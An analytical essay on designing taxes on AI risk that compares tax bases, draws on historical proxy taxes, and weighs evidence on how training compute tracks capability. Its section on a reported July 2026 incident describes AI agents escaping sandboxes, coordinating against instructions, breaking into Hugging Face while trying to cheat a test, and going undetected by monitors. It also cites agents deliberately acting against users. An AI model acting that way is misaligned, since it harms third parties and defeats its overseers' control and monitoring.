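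Revenue is easier to audit than any other measure of use, because companies already keep accounts of it. It shows how much a developer sells and roughly what it can afford to pay. But it leaves out free services, published weights and a developer's own use of its models. A tax on revenue can also penalise caution. If a developer raises its prices by 20 per cent to cover the cost of vetting customers, and those customers stay, its tax bill also rises by 20 per cent.

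California's SB 53 uses revenue for a more suitable purpose, separating large frontier developers from small ones. The threshold is $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliated companies. Revenue is a sensible way to decide which developers can afford extra paperwork, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

### Moving the work in-house

Faivre and Cen find that a token or API tax would miss much of the work that produces models such as GPT and Claude, because developers do that work before anyone buys a token. They add that the tax would encourage companies to shift to computing that doesn't pass through a taxed interface.

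Suppose a bank pays an AI provider $50 million a year, and running an open-weight model on its own servers would cost $55 million. Without a tax, the bank stays with the provider. A 20 per cent tax raises the provider's price to $60 million, so the bank switches and the government collects nothing. The switch could also increase the risk, because the provider can no longer monitor what the bank's agents are doing.

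Faivre and Cen suggest that a low tax might not have this effect on companies for which AI is only a tool, since developing a model from scratch is expensive. That argument is weaker now that a company can download a finished model. The move would be easiest for AI developers, which could stop selling tokens to a software company, use their own models to write the same software, and sell that instead.

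Exempting business customers would widen the gap. Korinek and Lockwood recommend such an exemption for token taxes that raise revenue, but in a tax aimed at catastrophic risk it would leave out most of the agents that worry people.

Faivre and Cen's own remedy is to tax all use of data-centre compute, including a company's use of its own machines. They say the tax would have to be charged per unit of compute, since a company that uses its own servers makes no purchase to tax. This would close much of the gap, but it would tax training as well as deployment.

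### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how much this gap matters. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to prevent open access to the internet, and intended the agents to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

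The test involved tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described it as the most severe activity of its kind the company had found.

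A tax on tokens sold, users or revenue would not have applied to the agents' activity in this incident, because OpenAI was running them for its own purposes. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work. A token tax might have applied to METR's investigation, which used roughly $400,000 of API credits, but a revenue tax would not have, because OpenAI supplied the credits free.

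A training-compute tax would at least have covered the internal model. OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the tax on each would probably have been similar, even though only GPT-5.6 Sol was for sale.

But the incident also provides the best evidence for charging by use. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during this kind of evaluation, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The model's training compute is the same either way, so a training tax would be the same too. The figure comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. But even a tenfold reduction would mean that the conditions in which a developer runs a model matter a great deal.

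Agents have misbehaved inside developers in other cases too. A METR study published in May 2026 examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The law on internal use is unsettled. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames. Ansari cites research concluding that the AI Act applies to internal systems, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what developers must do when they run them. SB 53 addresses internal use more directly, requiring large frontier developers to summarize their assessments of the catastrophic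 risk from it and send those summaries to the state.

### A few malicious users and private hardware

Legislators could partly close the gap for internal use by making developers report it. Open-weight models on private machines are harder to tax, since the user may be a student with a laptop or a criminal group with a rented warehouse. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many people put open-weight models three to six months behind the closed models involved in the July attack.

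Private use can also be protective. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The company instead ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own systems to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). A tax on sales would have missed this use too, which in this case would have been a good thing.

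The table compares what each tax would charge in three situations.

| Tax base | OpenAI's test in July | One malicious customer | Open-weight model on private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | Nothing | A few dollars | Nothing |
| All inference compute | Same rate as a harmless test | A few dollars | Nothing, unless the owner reports it |
| Users | Nothing | Same as any other user | Nothing |
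| Revenue | Nothing | A share of the subscription | Nothing |
| Autonomy granted | Low rate for a closed sandbox | Nothing if the person only chats | Nothing, unless the owner reports it |

A government could tax the publication of model weights instead of their use. Faivre and Cen give the unrestricted availability of models without safeguards as an example of irreversible harm, which they would price upstream. But the publisher would have to pay before anyone knew who would download the model or what for. The rate would therefore depend on an estimate of what the model could do, so the government would again be taxing capabilities.

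### Charging for autonomy

Of these bases, autonomy is the most closely connected to losing control of a model. An agent that is out of control or working for a criminal can do far more damage if it can reach the internet, use passwords and work for days without a person checking it. A tax on autonomy would still miss a terrorist who asks a chatbot for advice and carries out the attack himself, because a person is in charge at every step.

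One possible unit is the unsupervised agent-hour, weighted by what the agent may do:

weighted hours = agents × unsupervised hours per agent × permission weight

An hour counts as unsupervised unless a person approves each action before it takes effect. The weights should reflect relative danger. An invented scale might run as follows:

| What the agent can reach | Weight |
|---|---|
| A closed sandbox with no network | 0.01 |
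| The company's own files and tools | 0.2 |
| The open internet | 1 |
| The open internet, with passwords or money | 5 |

Suppose an unsupervised hour on the open internet carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Its expected harm is $10, so that is the tax on one weighted hour. A company with four groups of agents might then receive this bill for a month:

| Work | Unsupervised hours | Weight | Weighted hours | Tax |
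|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails that staff approve | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | $0 |
| Writing code in the company's own systems | 500,000 | 0.2 | 100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Researching on the web | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Attacking practice targets in a closed sandbox | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | $10,000 |

The company could save money by having staff check more of the agents' work or by cutting off internet access where an agent doesn't need it. Both changes would usually make an accident less likely, whereas the changes a company would make to reduce a tax on tokens or users might not.

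The last row resembles the July test. If those agents escaped and found passwords, the correct weight would be 5 and the tax would be $5 million, 500 times the original bill. OpenAI would owe only $10,000 if the tax were based on the access a company grants, because it had not granted its agents that access. It would owe the full $5 million if the tax were based on the access they actually had, but OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it began. Thezvi objected to Slesinsky's proposal partly because tax officials work far too slowly to stop a dangerous AI. A corrective tax can work even if it is collected late, provided the company expects it and takes precautions, but a company that believes its sandbox is secure has no reason to expect the larger bill.

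The government could instead presume that every sandbox leaks and charge the highest rate until the developer proves otherwise, as with the high default charge for untested models. This might not have changed much in July. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about, so an inspector could easily have approved the low rate. The higher rate would also make safety testing more expensive, including the tests a capability tax would depend on.

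The low rate could end at the first sign of an escape. OpenAI had such signs before July. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing the internal system that supplied their software. According to OpenAI, the responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A much higher charge from that date would have given the company a reason to stop it, but also a reason to avoid finding such signs.

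Legislators would also have to decide whether a person must supervise the agents. OpenAI says its current automated monitors, which read an agent's reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the monitors were not running on that test. A tax discount for approved monitors would reward developers for using them everywhere, provided someone outside the company checked how often the monitors miss an attack.

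### Lowering the bill without lowering the risk

A company could reduce its weighted hours without making its agents safer. If its chips ran twice as fast, the web-research agents would take the same actions in half the time, and the tax on them would fall from $2 million to $1 million. The company could also run one counted agent that directs fifty uncounted helpers.

Staff approval is just as easy to fake. Suppose each research agent bundles an hour's actions into one request and each employee handles requests from 1,000 agents, which leaves 3.6 seconds per request. Covering all 200,000 hours would take 200 hours of staff time. At $50 an hour, that would cost $10,000 and save $2 million in tax. The law could set a minimum time for each approval but could not make the employee understand what the agent was doing.

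Counting unsupervised inference compute instead of hours would solve the problems of faster chips and uncounted helpers, because the same work on the same model would use about the same number of FLOP. It would not help with false approvals or with the permission weights, which are the hardest part to define. For many of the tasks, OpenAI's agents were configured without internet access, but they could send requests to an internal server that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. To assign the right weight, an auditor would have to trace everything an agent could reach through other systems, including routes that depend on flaws nobody has discovered.

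## What happened when governments taxed a stand-in

The claims so far about how developers would lower their tax bills rest mostly on invented numbers. But governments have taxed stand-ins for more than three centuries, and surviving records show whether people who wanted to pay less changed the thing the government cared about or only the stand-in it measured.

### Windows as a sign of wealth

England began taxing windows in 1696. The government wanted richer people to pay more, and a house with many windows usually belonged to someone with money. Collectors could count windows from the street, whereas an earlier tax on fireplaces had required them to come indoors, which people resented. But the proxy was rough. Adam Smith noted that a country house renting for £10 could have more windows than a London house renting for £500 (Oates and Schwab, 2015, *The Window Tax*).

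From 1747, the window tax exempted houses with fewer than ten windows. Houses with ten or more were taxed on every window, at a rate that rose at 15 windows and again at 20. The tenth window therefore added 60 pence a year to the tax bill, more than 1 per cent of an average annual income. Oates and Schwab collected tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 496 houses, most of them in the market town of Ludlow.

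| Windows | Rate per window | Tax added by the first window in the band | Houses one window below the band | Houses with the band's first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 6 pence | 60 pence | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 15–19 | 9 pence | 51 pence | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 or more | 12 pence | 69 pence | 6.5% | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament extended the window tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4 per cent had exactly seven windows and only 2.9 per cent had eight. In the earlier sample, 3.0 per cent had seven. The later houses were in a different part of England, but local taste is unlikely to explain the sharp drop between seven windows and eight.

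Bricking up a window lowered an owner's tax without changing the wealth that the window count stood in for. To estimate the harm from such changes, Oates and Schwab simulated how many windows 1,000 households would choose with and without a tax like that of 1747. The tax reduced the average from 16.2 windows to 14.1. The loss to households, beyond the tax they paid, came to 13.4 per cent of the revenue. For households at the cut-offs, it was 62 per cent of the tax they paid, and those that stopped at nine windows gave up light and air while the government collected nothing from them. These figures are rough, and Oates and Schwab had no independent evidence to check how strongly their simulated households responded to price.

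The tax also damaged people's health. Landlords paid the tax on city tenements, so they could save money by blocking windows, which left their tenants in the dark. A doctor in Carlisle traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people in 1781 to a badly ventilated house shared by six poor families. His diagnosis may have been wrong, but medical officers petitioned for the tax's abolition in 1846, and Parliament repealed it in 1851. The simulation values windows at what their occupants would pay for them, so it probably leaves out disease that spread to the neighbours.

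Even a window was hard to define. In 1848 a Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar, and in 1850 people were still asking the Chancellor of the Exchequer to clarify what counted as a window. Some householders covered their windows until the collector had gone. The 1747 law fined people 20 shillings for each blocked window they reopened without telling the tax surveyor, at least 20 times the annual tax on that window.

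### The horsepower tax

Britain taxed cars by a formula that the Royal Automobile Club (RAC) had devised in about 1906 to estimate an engine's power:

taxable horsepower = bore² × number of cylinders ÷ 2.5

The bore is the width of a cylinder in inches. The formula ignores the stroke, which is the distance the piston travels. Motor Sport explained the reasoning in 1924. In a good engine of 1906, the average pressure on the piston was 90 pounds per square inch, the piston moved at 1,000 feet per minute, and 75 per cent of the power survived friction. A piston in a four-stroke engine delivers power on one stroke in four, and one horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds per minute. The power per cylinder was therefore:

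0.75 × 90 × (π/4 × bore²) × 1,000 ÷ (4 × 33,000) ≈ 0.4 × bore²

A longer stroke did not add power at the time, because the heavy moving parts turned more slowly. Engines then improved, and the RAC horsepower formula no longer measured their power, but the government kept using it for tax, as Grace's Guide's *RAC Horsepower* recounts.

The tax was £1 a year per horsepower from 1921, according to an unnamed history quoted in the online forum thread *British Makes*. At that rate, two four-cylinder engines of equal displacement (the total volume their pistons sweep) could owe very different amounts:

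| | Narrow engine | Wide engine |
|---|---|---|
| Bore | 2.5 inches | 3.16 inches |
| Stroke | 4 inches | 2.5 inches |
| Displacement | About 1,290 cc | About 1,290 cc |
| Taxable horsepower | 10 | 16 |
| Annual tax | £10 | £16 |

A manufacturer could also enlarge an engine without adding any tax by lengthening its stroke. *Rating of Engines* (Papers Past, 1914), a newspaper's reply to a reader, describes two four-cylinder engines that had the same 75 mm bore and the same rating. One had a stroke of 180 mm and the other 81 mm, so the first had more than twice the displacement.

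Commercial Motor reported in 1951 that before the Second World War, the average British engine had a stroke about 1.44 times its bore, compared with about 1.27 on the Continent. For a given displacement and number of cylinders, taxable horsepower is proportional to (stroke ÷ bore)^(−2/3), so the British proportions reduced the tax by about 8 per cent relative to Continental ones. Other differences between the two industries may explain part of the gap, but Commercial Motor called the formula an artificial restriction on design and described a shift to shorter strokes after it ended.

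The tax was also heavy on American cars. *British Makes* gives an annual charge of £23 for a Ford Model T and £12 for a Morris Cowley. This protected British manufacturers at home but left them trying to export engines designed around a British tax. In January 1945, the Chancellor announced that from 1946 the tax would instead be £1 per 100 cc of displacement. Each of the two engines in the table would then owe about £13. Papers Past's *Motor Car Tax* predicted that manufacturers hoping to export would be especially pleased, but it gives no estimate of the sales they had lost. According to *British Makes*, however, the horsepower tax lasted until 1947, when a flat rate replaced it.

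### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy rules regulate fuel economy directly, but they set easier targets for heavier cars because saving fuel is harder in a heavy car. Under the older of two recent schedules, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at that weight. Adding a few kilograms to a car just below the threshold therefore lowered its target by 19 per cent. Each manufacturer had to meet the average of its cars' targets.

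Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, tested whether manufacturers added weight in response. In their 2014 working paper, they fitted a smooth curve to the weights of the models on sale and compared the number of models at each cut-off with the number the curve predicted. There were 3.75 times as many models as predicted at 1,520 kg and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. When the government introduced new cut-offs in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights.

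Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10 per cent of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. By a rough calculation in the working paper, the added weight would cause about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

Manufacturers also improved fuel economy. In 2009 Japan began subsidising individual models that met the new standard early. Most of the ordinary cars that qualified had become heavier and more economical. For kei-cars, a class of very small cars, the target barely changed with weight, and most of those that qualified had become more economical and slightly lighter. Kei-car buyers may care more about fuel economy than other drivers, so the flatter target may not explain the whole difference.

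Weight-based targets also had an advantage, because they spread the cost of compliance more evenly. High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*, reports that they were more efficient than a single target for every car. But they cost twice as much as a single target with trading, which let manufacturers that beat the target sell credits to those that missed it.

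A compute tax with a lower rate for some kinds of training would give developers a similar incentive. If the lower rate applied to runs that used at least 20 per cent of their compute for safety research, a developer at 18 per cent could add easy but useless safety experiments to qualify.

Cut-offs affect behaviour even when the government taxes the right thing. The United States and Canada have used taxes and rebates that change in steps with a car's fuel economy. According to R&D World, the economists Joel Slemrod and James Sallee found that manufacturers adjusted details such as tyres and aerodynamics to get cars just past the next step. These cars used less fuel, but the tax gave manufacturers no reason to improve them further unless they could reach another step.

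### Sweden's charge on measured emissions

Since 1992, Sweden has charged large combustion plants for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit. These gases contribute to respiratory disease and acidification. The charge began at 40 kronor, or about $5, and rose to 50 kronor in 2008, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency.

It would have been much easier for the government to tax fuel instead. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, explain why a fuel tax works for sulphur dioxide but not for nitrogen oxides. All the sulphur comes from the fuel, so a tax on the fuel's sulphur content is accurate unless the plant cleans its smoke, and a refund can allow for that. The amount of nitrogen oxides also depends on the temperature and oxygen supply in the furnace. In 1997 the dirtiest of the 372 plants in the scheme emitted 30 times as much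 nitrogen oxides per unit of energy as the cleanest, but a tax on energy output would have charged both plants the same for each unit.

Each plant had to monitor its emissions continuously. *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) estimates that this cost between 140,000 and 193,000 kronor a year, or about 20 per cent of the scheme's total cost to society. Small plants could not afford it, so at first the charge covered only plants producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours of energy a year.

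To stop small plants from undercutting large ones, the government returned almost all the money to the plants that paid, in proportion to the energy they produced. Suppose the average plant emits 400 kg per GWh, roughly the level in 1992, and two plants each produce 100 GWh. At 40 kronor per kilogram, each gets a refund of 1.6 million kronor. A plant that emits 200 kg per GWh pays 800,000 kronor and gains 800,000 overall, while one that emits 600 kg pays 2.4 million and loses 800,000. Both still save nearly 40 kronor for each kilogram they cut.

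Emissions per GWh fell from 407 kg in 1992 to 205 kg in 2007. Energy output rose by 77 per cent over the same period, partly because the government brought smaller plants into the scheme, so total emissions stayed at about 15,000 tonnes. By 2023, according to Naturvårdsverket, emissions had fallen to 11,925 tonnes on output of 68,236 GWh, or about 175 kg per GWh.

The plants that joined in 1996 and 1997 provide the best evidence that the charge caused much of the improvement. When they joined, they emitted about as much per GWh as the original plants had in 1992, and their emissions began falling immediately. The agency also estimated that the legal limits on individual plants would have cut emissions by only 5,960 tonnes a year, about a third of the reduction plants achieved through new equipment and better-tuned furnaces.

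Measurement directly helped plants reduce emissions, because operators could see which adjustments worked. About a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing. But changes that reduced nitrogen oxides often increased pollutants the charge did not cover, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia, and that extra pollution made up about 23 per cent of the scheme's total cost.

Some plants may also have kept their output just below 50 GWh to avoid the charge. When the government lowered the limit to 40 GWh in 1996, fifteen of the plants that joined were producing between 50 and 55 GWh. Those fifteen accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the scheme's output, so any avoidance did little harm.

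The refund also leads firms to rely too much on cleaner technology and too little on cutting production, as Hagem, Hoel and Sterner point out. But the refund probably helped make the high charge politically possible. France taxed nitrogen oxides at less than 1 per cent of the Swedish rate. When the Swedish agency proposed turning the charge into an ordinary tax, Skogsindustrierna and Energiföretagen Sverige (2023), which represent forestry and energy companies, objected and partly credited the refund for the high rate. Their members stood to lose the refund, but Sterner and Höglund make the same argument.

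### What carries over to compute

A compute tax should not have notches. Suppose a developer owes nothing on a run of up to 10^26 FLOP, but above that owes $1 million per 10^24 FLOP on the whole run. The tax on a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would be $130 million, so the developer would stop at the cut-off unless the last 3 × 10^25 FLOP were worth at least $130 million more than they cost to buy. If the tax fell only on the excess, it would be $30 million. The window records suggest that many developers would stop at the cut-off, but a tax office might be unable to prove that they did so to avoid the tax. The spikes are obvious among 496 houses, whereas a handful of frontier models a year could end up just under the limit by chance.

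Payers also look for the cheapest way to reduce whatever is taxed. Homeowners could brick up windows at little cost, and carmakers could build usable engines with narrow cylinders and a long stroke. A Swedish plant could not lower its measured emissions so easily without emitting less. For compute, the nearest equivalent to the long-stroke engine is a more efficient training algorithm, which could make FLOP an outdated guide to danger, just as the RAC formula became an outdated guide to power.

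Sweden's experience supports spending a lot on measurement. In 1992 the charge collected 612 million kronor from 181 production units, according to Naturvårdsverket, or about 3.4 million each before refunds. Monitoring cost each unit about 5 per cent of that. The same share of a $1 billion tax on a frontier model would pay for $50 million of testing. But no amount of money would let testers measure catastrophic risk the way a chimney sensor continuously measures pollution, because a capability test only samples what a model might do. Even chimney sensors need checking, and in 2023 the Swedish agency rejected some of the measurements from 20 of the 289 plants.

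Refunds would work less well for AI. Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, say that a refunded charge gives about the same incentive as a tax only if there are many producers. A firm with 40 per cent of the industry's output gets back 40 per cent of any extra charge it pays, so cutting its charge by $100 million would save it only $60 million. No owner in the Swedish scheme had ever produced more than 12 per cent of the energy. The refund would also have to be based on a common unit of useful output, and AI has nothing as simple as a gigawatt-hour.

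The British taxes are weaker evidence about a corrective tax, because the government used them mainly to raise money, and the window tax was meant to reflect ability to pay. Windows did no harm, so every bricked-up window was a loss. But training less might make a catastrophe less likely, so the 13.4 per cent loss from the window tax is weak evidence of how much society would lose from a compute tax.

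Avoidance, on the other hand, could matter more under a compute tax, because the one developer in ten who escapes it could account for most of the risk. With a window tax, the government still collects most of its money if one household in ten escapes.

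## How closely training compute tracks dangerous capability

The RAC formula predicted engine power fairly well when it was new but became inaccurate later. It is less clear that training compute is a good guide to danger even now. Compute would have to predict a model's general capability, which would have to predict dangerous capability, which in turn would have to predict expected harm. Researchers have plenty of data on how compute affects general capability, some on how general capability relates to dangerous capability, and almost none on how dangerous capability leads to harm.

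### Scaling laws

The best-established scaling laws predict a model's loss, or prediction error. In the version that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, loss depends on the number of parameters and training tokens:

loss = floor + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

The floor is the error that no amount of scaling removes. Each tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the parameter term by the same proportion, and the token term shrinks in the same way as the number of tokens grows. Developers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from small training runs, so they can predict the loss of a large run before paying for it.

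Particular abilities are harder to predict. A test score usually stays near the level of guessing, climbs over some range of compute and then flattens near the top. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that most models below 10^24 FLOP scored little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Someone who had seen only the smaller models would have had little warning of the climb. The ability to plan a cyberattack might appear in the same way, and the developer could not tell from the loss when it would.

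### Compute and general capability

The research institute Epoch AI has some of the best public data on this. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it.

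Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Their method for estimating capability doesn't use compute, so this relationship is not an artifact of the method. Their main text gives no correlation coefficient, though Epoch AI elsewhere calls the relationship strong.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 standard benchmarks into a capability score. For base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned for chat, the rank correlation between this score and compute was 0.965. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the models by compute and by capability gave the same order.

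A much larger sample gives a weaker result. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the performance of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in performance, while 47 per cent was specific to individual models. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. However, most of the sample consists of variants of 211 base models, and the study usually gives each variant the compute of its base model, so its compute figures usually cannot explain differences between variants of the same base model.

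Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. They got this figure by breaking down the scores of the best models from the start and end of the period, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and they estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. This is good evidence that scale pushed the frontier forward, but it is little evidence that compute can be used to distinguish rival frontier models from the same year, so it supports the tax less strongly than it first appears to.

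### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably used less training compute. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference about as large as the frontier usually gains in a year. Ho and colleagues used three families of Llama models to estimate how capability rises with compute. By their central estimate, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to achieve the gain through scale alone.

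Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial run on bulk data (pre-training). Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training much more productive. To illustrate roughly, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. A tax proportional to training compute would fall by almost 90%.

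OpenAI used these methods on a smaller model, probably because applying them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken too long and required too many experiments. Epoch AI compared only the final training runs. It thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A tax on all upstream compute might therefore have been higher for GPT-5.

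### Hooker's critique and the models since

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better data and training methods were helping small models overtake much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with less than 5 per cent as many parameters. Hooker also argued that nobody could justify a particular threshold, because researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would emerge at which scale. She proposed a threshold that moves with each year's models, alongside an index that combines several measures of risk.

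These examples are weaker evidence against a compute tax than they look. They compare models by parameter count, but a developer can put a lot of compute into a small model by training it on more text. Hooker agrees that some risks grow with scale, such as toxic output and leaks of memorised data, but these are not catastrophic.

Training compute has become a less reliable guide to which models are the most capable. The usual defence of the proxy, which Transformer made in 2024, was that the frontier models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. But by September 2025, according to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest training runs had meanwhile been growing fivefold each year. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat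 other companies' best models. GPT-4.5 was larger than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, but an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding.

Some models came close to the frontier with far less compute. A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 each used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. A 2025 Epoch AI analysis found that leading open-weight models were on average only about three months behind the best models. The true gap may be wider, because some evidence suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for benchmarks.

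A more modest version of the reply is still reasonable. A model trained with very little compute is unlikely to lead the field in general capability, but the developer with the biggest training run doesn't necessarily have the best model.

The test is hard to run for 2026 because Epoch AI and the developers have published few compute estimates for closed models. A table Epoch AI published in May 2026 lists Gemini 3.5 Flash without a compute figure. According to the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, data on closed models is much more limited, especially for recent ones. Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5 is therefore difficult to check.

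The missing models are also the ones whose developers would pay most of the tax. Denain had to leave out o1 and many other top performers, and Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models. If post-training accounts for an unusually large share of those models' ability, the published data overstates how well compute predicts capability.

Compute estimates for closed models also disagree. Mertens and colleagues use a third-party figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, while the comment on DeepSeek and Kimi implies 3 to 6 × 10^26. At $2 million per 10^24 FLOP, the tax would be about $8 billion on the higher figure and $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion on the lower ones. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the third-party estimates, compute still accounted for most of the frontier's progress.

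Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in total compute in 2025, yet Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. This is weak evidence about how closely training compute tracks capability, because the totals include compute used to serve customers.

### Why the correlation weakens at the frontier

Compute can predict capability well across hundreds of models and badly among the few that would pay most of the tax. The share of the variation in capability that compute explains depends on how much compute varies within the group:

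share explained = (b × s)² ÷ ((b × s)² + e²)

Here b is the capability gained from ten times more compute, s is the standard deviation of compute, measured in factors of ten, and e is the standard deviation of capability due to everything else, such as data and training methods. The Llama estimate from Ho and colleagues gives a b of about 0.39. In the sample used by Mertens and colleagues, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. The table compares that spread with a hypothetical group of frontier models in which the ratio is only 3, and assumes an e of 0.2 for both groups.

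| | All models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, 95th percentile ÷ 5th | 1,321 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of compute (s) | 0.95 | 0.145 |
| Capability variation due to compute (b × s) | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Capability variation due to everything else (e) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share explained by compute | 77% | 7% |

A tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability in both columns. Compute explains less of the difference between frontier models because they all use similar amounts. In the data from Ho and colleagues, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other. A little over three times as much compute would close that gap, but so could a better training method.

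Ten times more training compute may raise scores less among models that already use the most compute. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers into two halves by compute. In the lower half, a tenfold increase would lift a score of 50 per cent to about 75 per cent, but in the upper half only to about 61 per cent.

The relationship between training compute and dangerous capability across all models is strong enough that a tax exempting the first 10^26 FLOP would spare most harmless small models. But the tax rate relies on the relationship among models above the exemption, which is weak, so the R² for that group limits the tax's benefit.

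If the tax is meant to make each developer train less, it doesn't have to rank rivals correctly, so a weak correlation between compute and capability among rivals doesn't refute the case for it. With its methods unchanged, a developer that used a tenth of the compute would get a model about 0.39 units less capable, or roughly eight months of recent progress at the frontier. But developers can also change their methods, and OpenAI got a better model out of a smaller run without any tax to encourage it.

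### From general to dangerous capability

The best direct evidence that compute tracks dangerous capability comes from Ren and colleagues. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The table gives the rank correlations for chat models. Compute estimates were available for 21 of the 26 models.

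| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cyber | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These are high correlations, but the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, so the frontier problem applies here as well. Answering questions about weapons is also much easier than making a weapon. A rank correlation shows only that larger models tend to score higher, while setting a tax requires knowing how much more dangerous they are.

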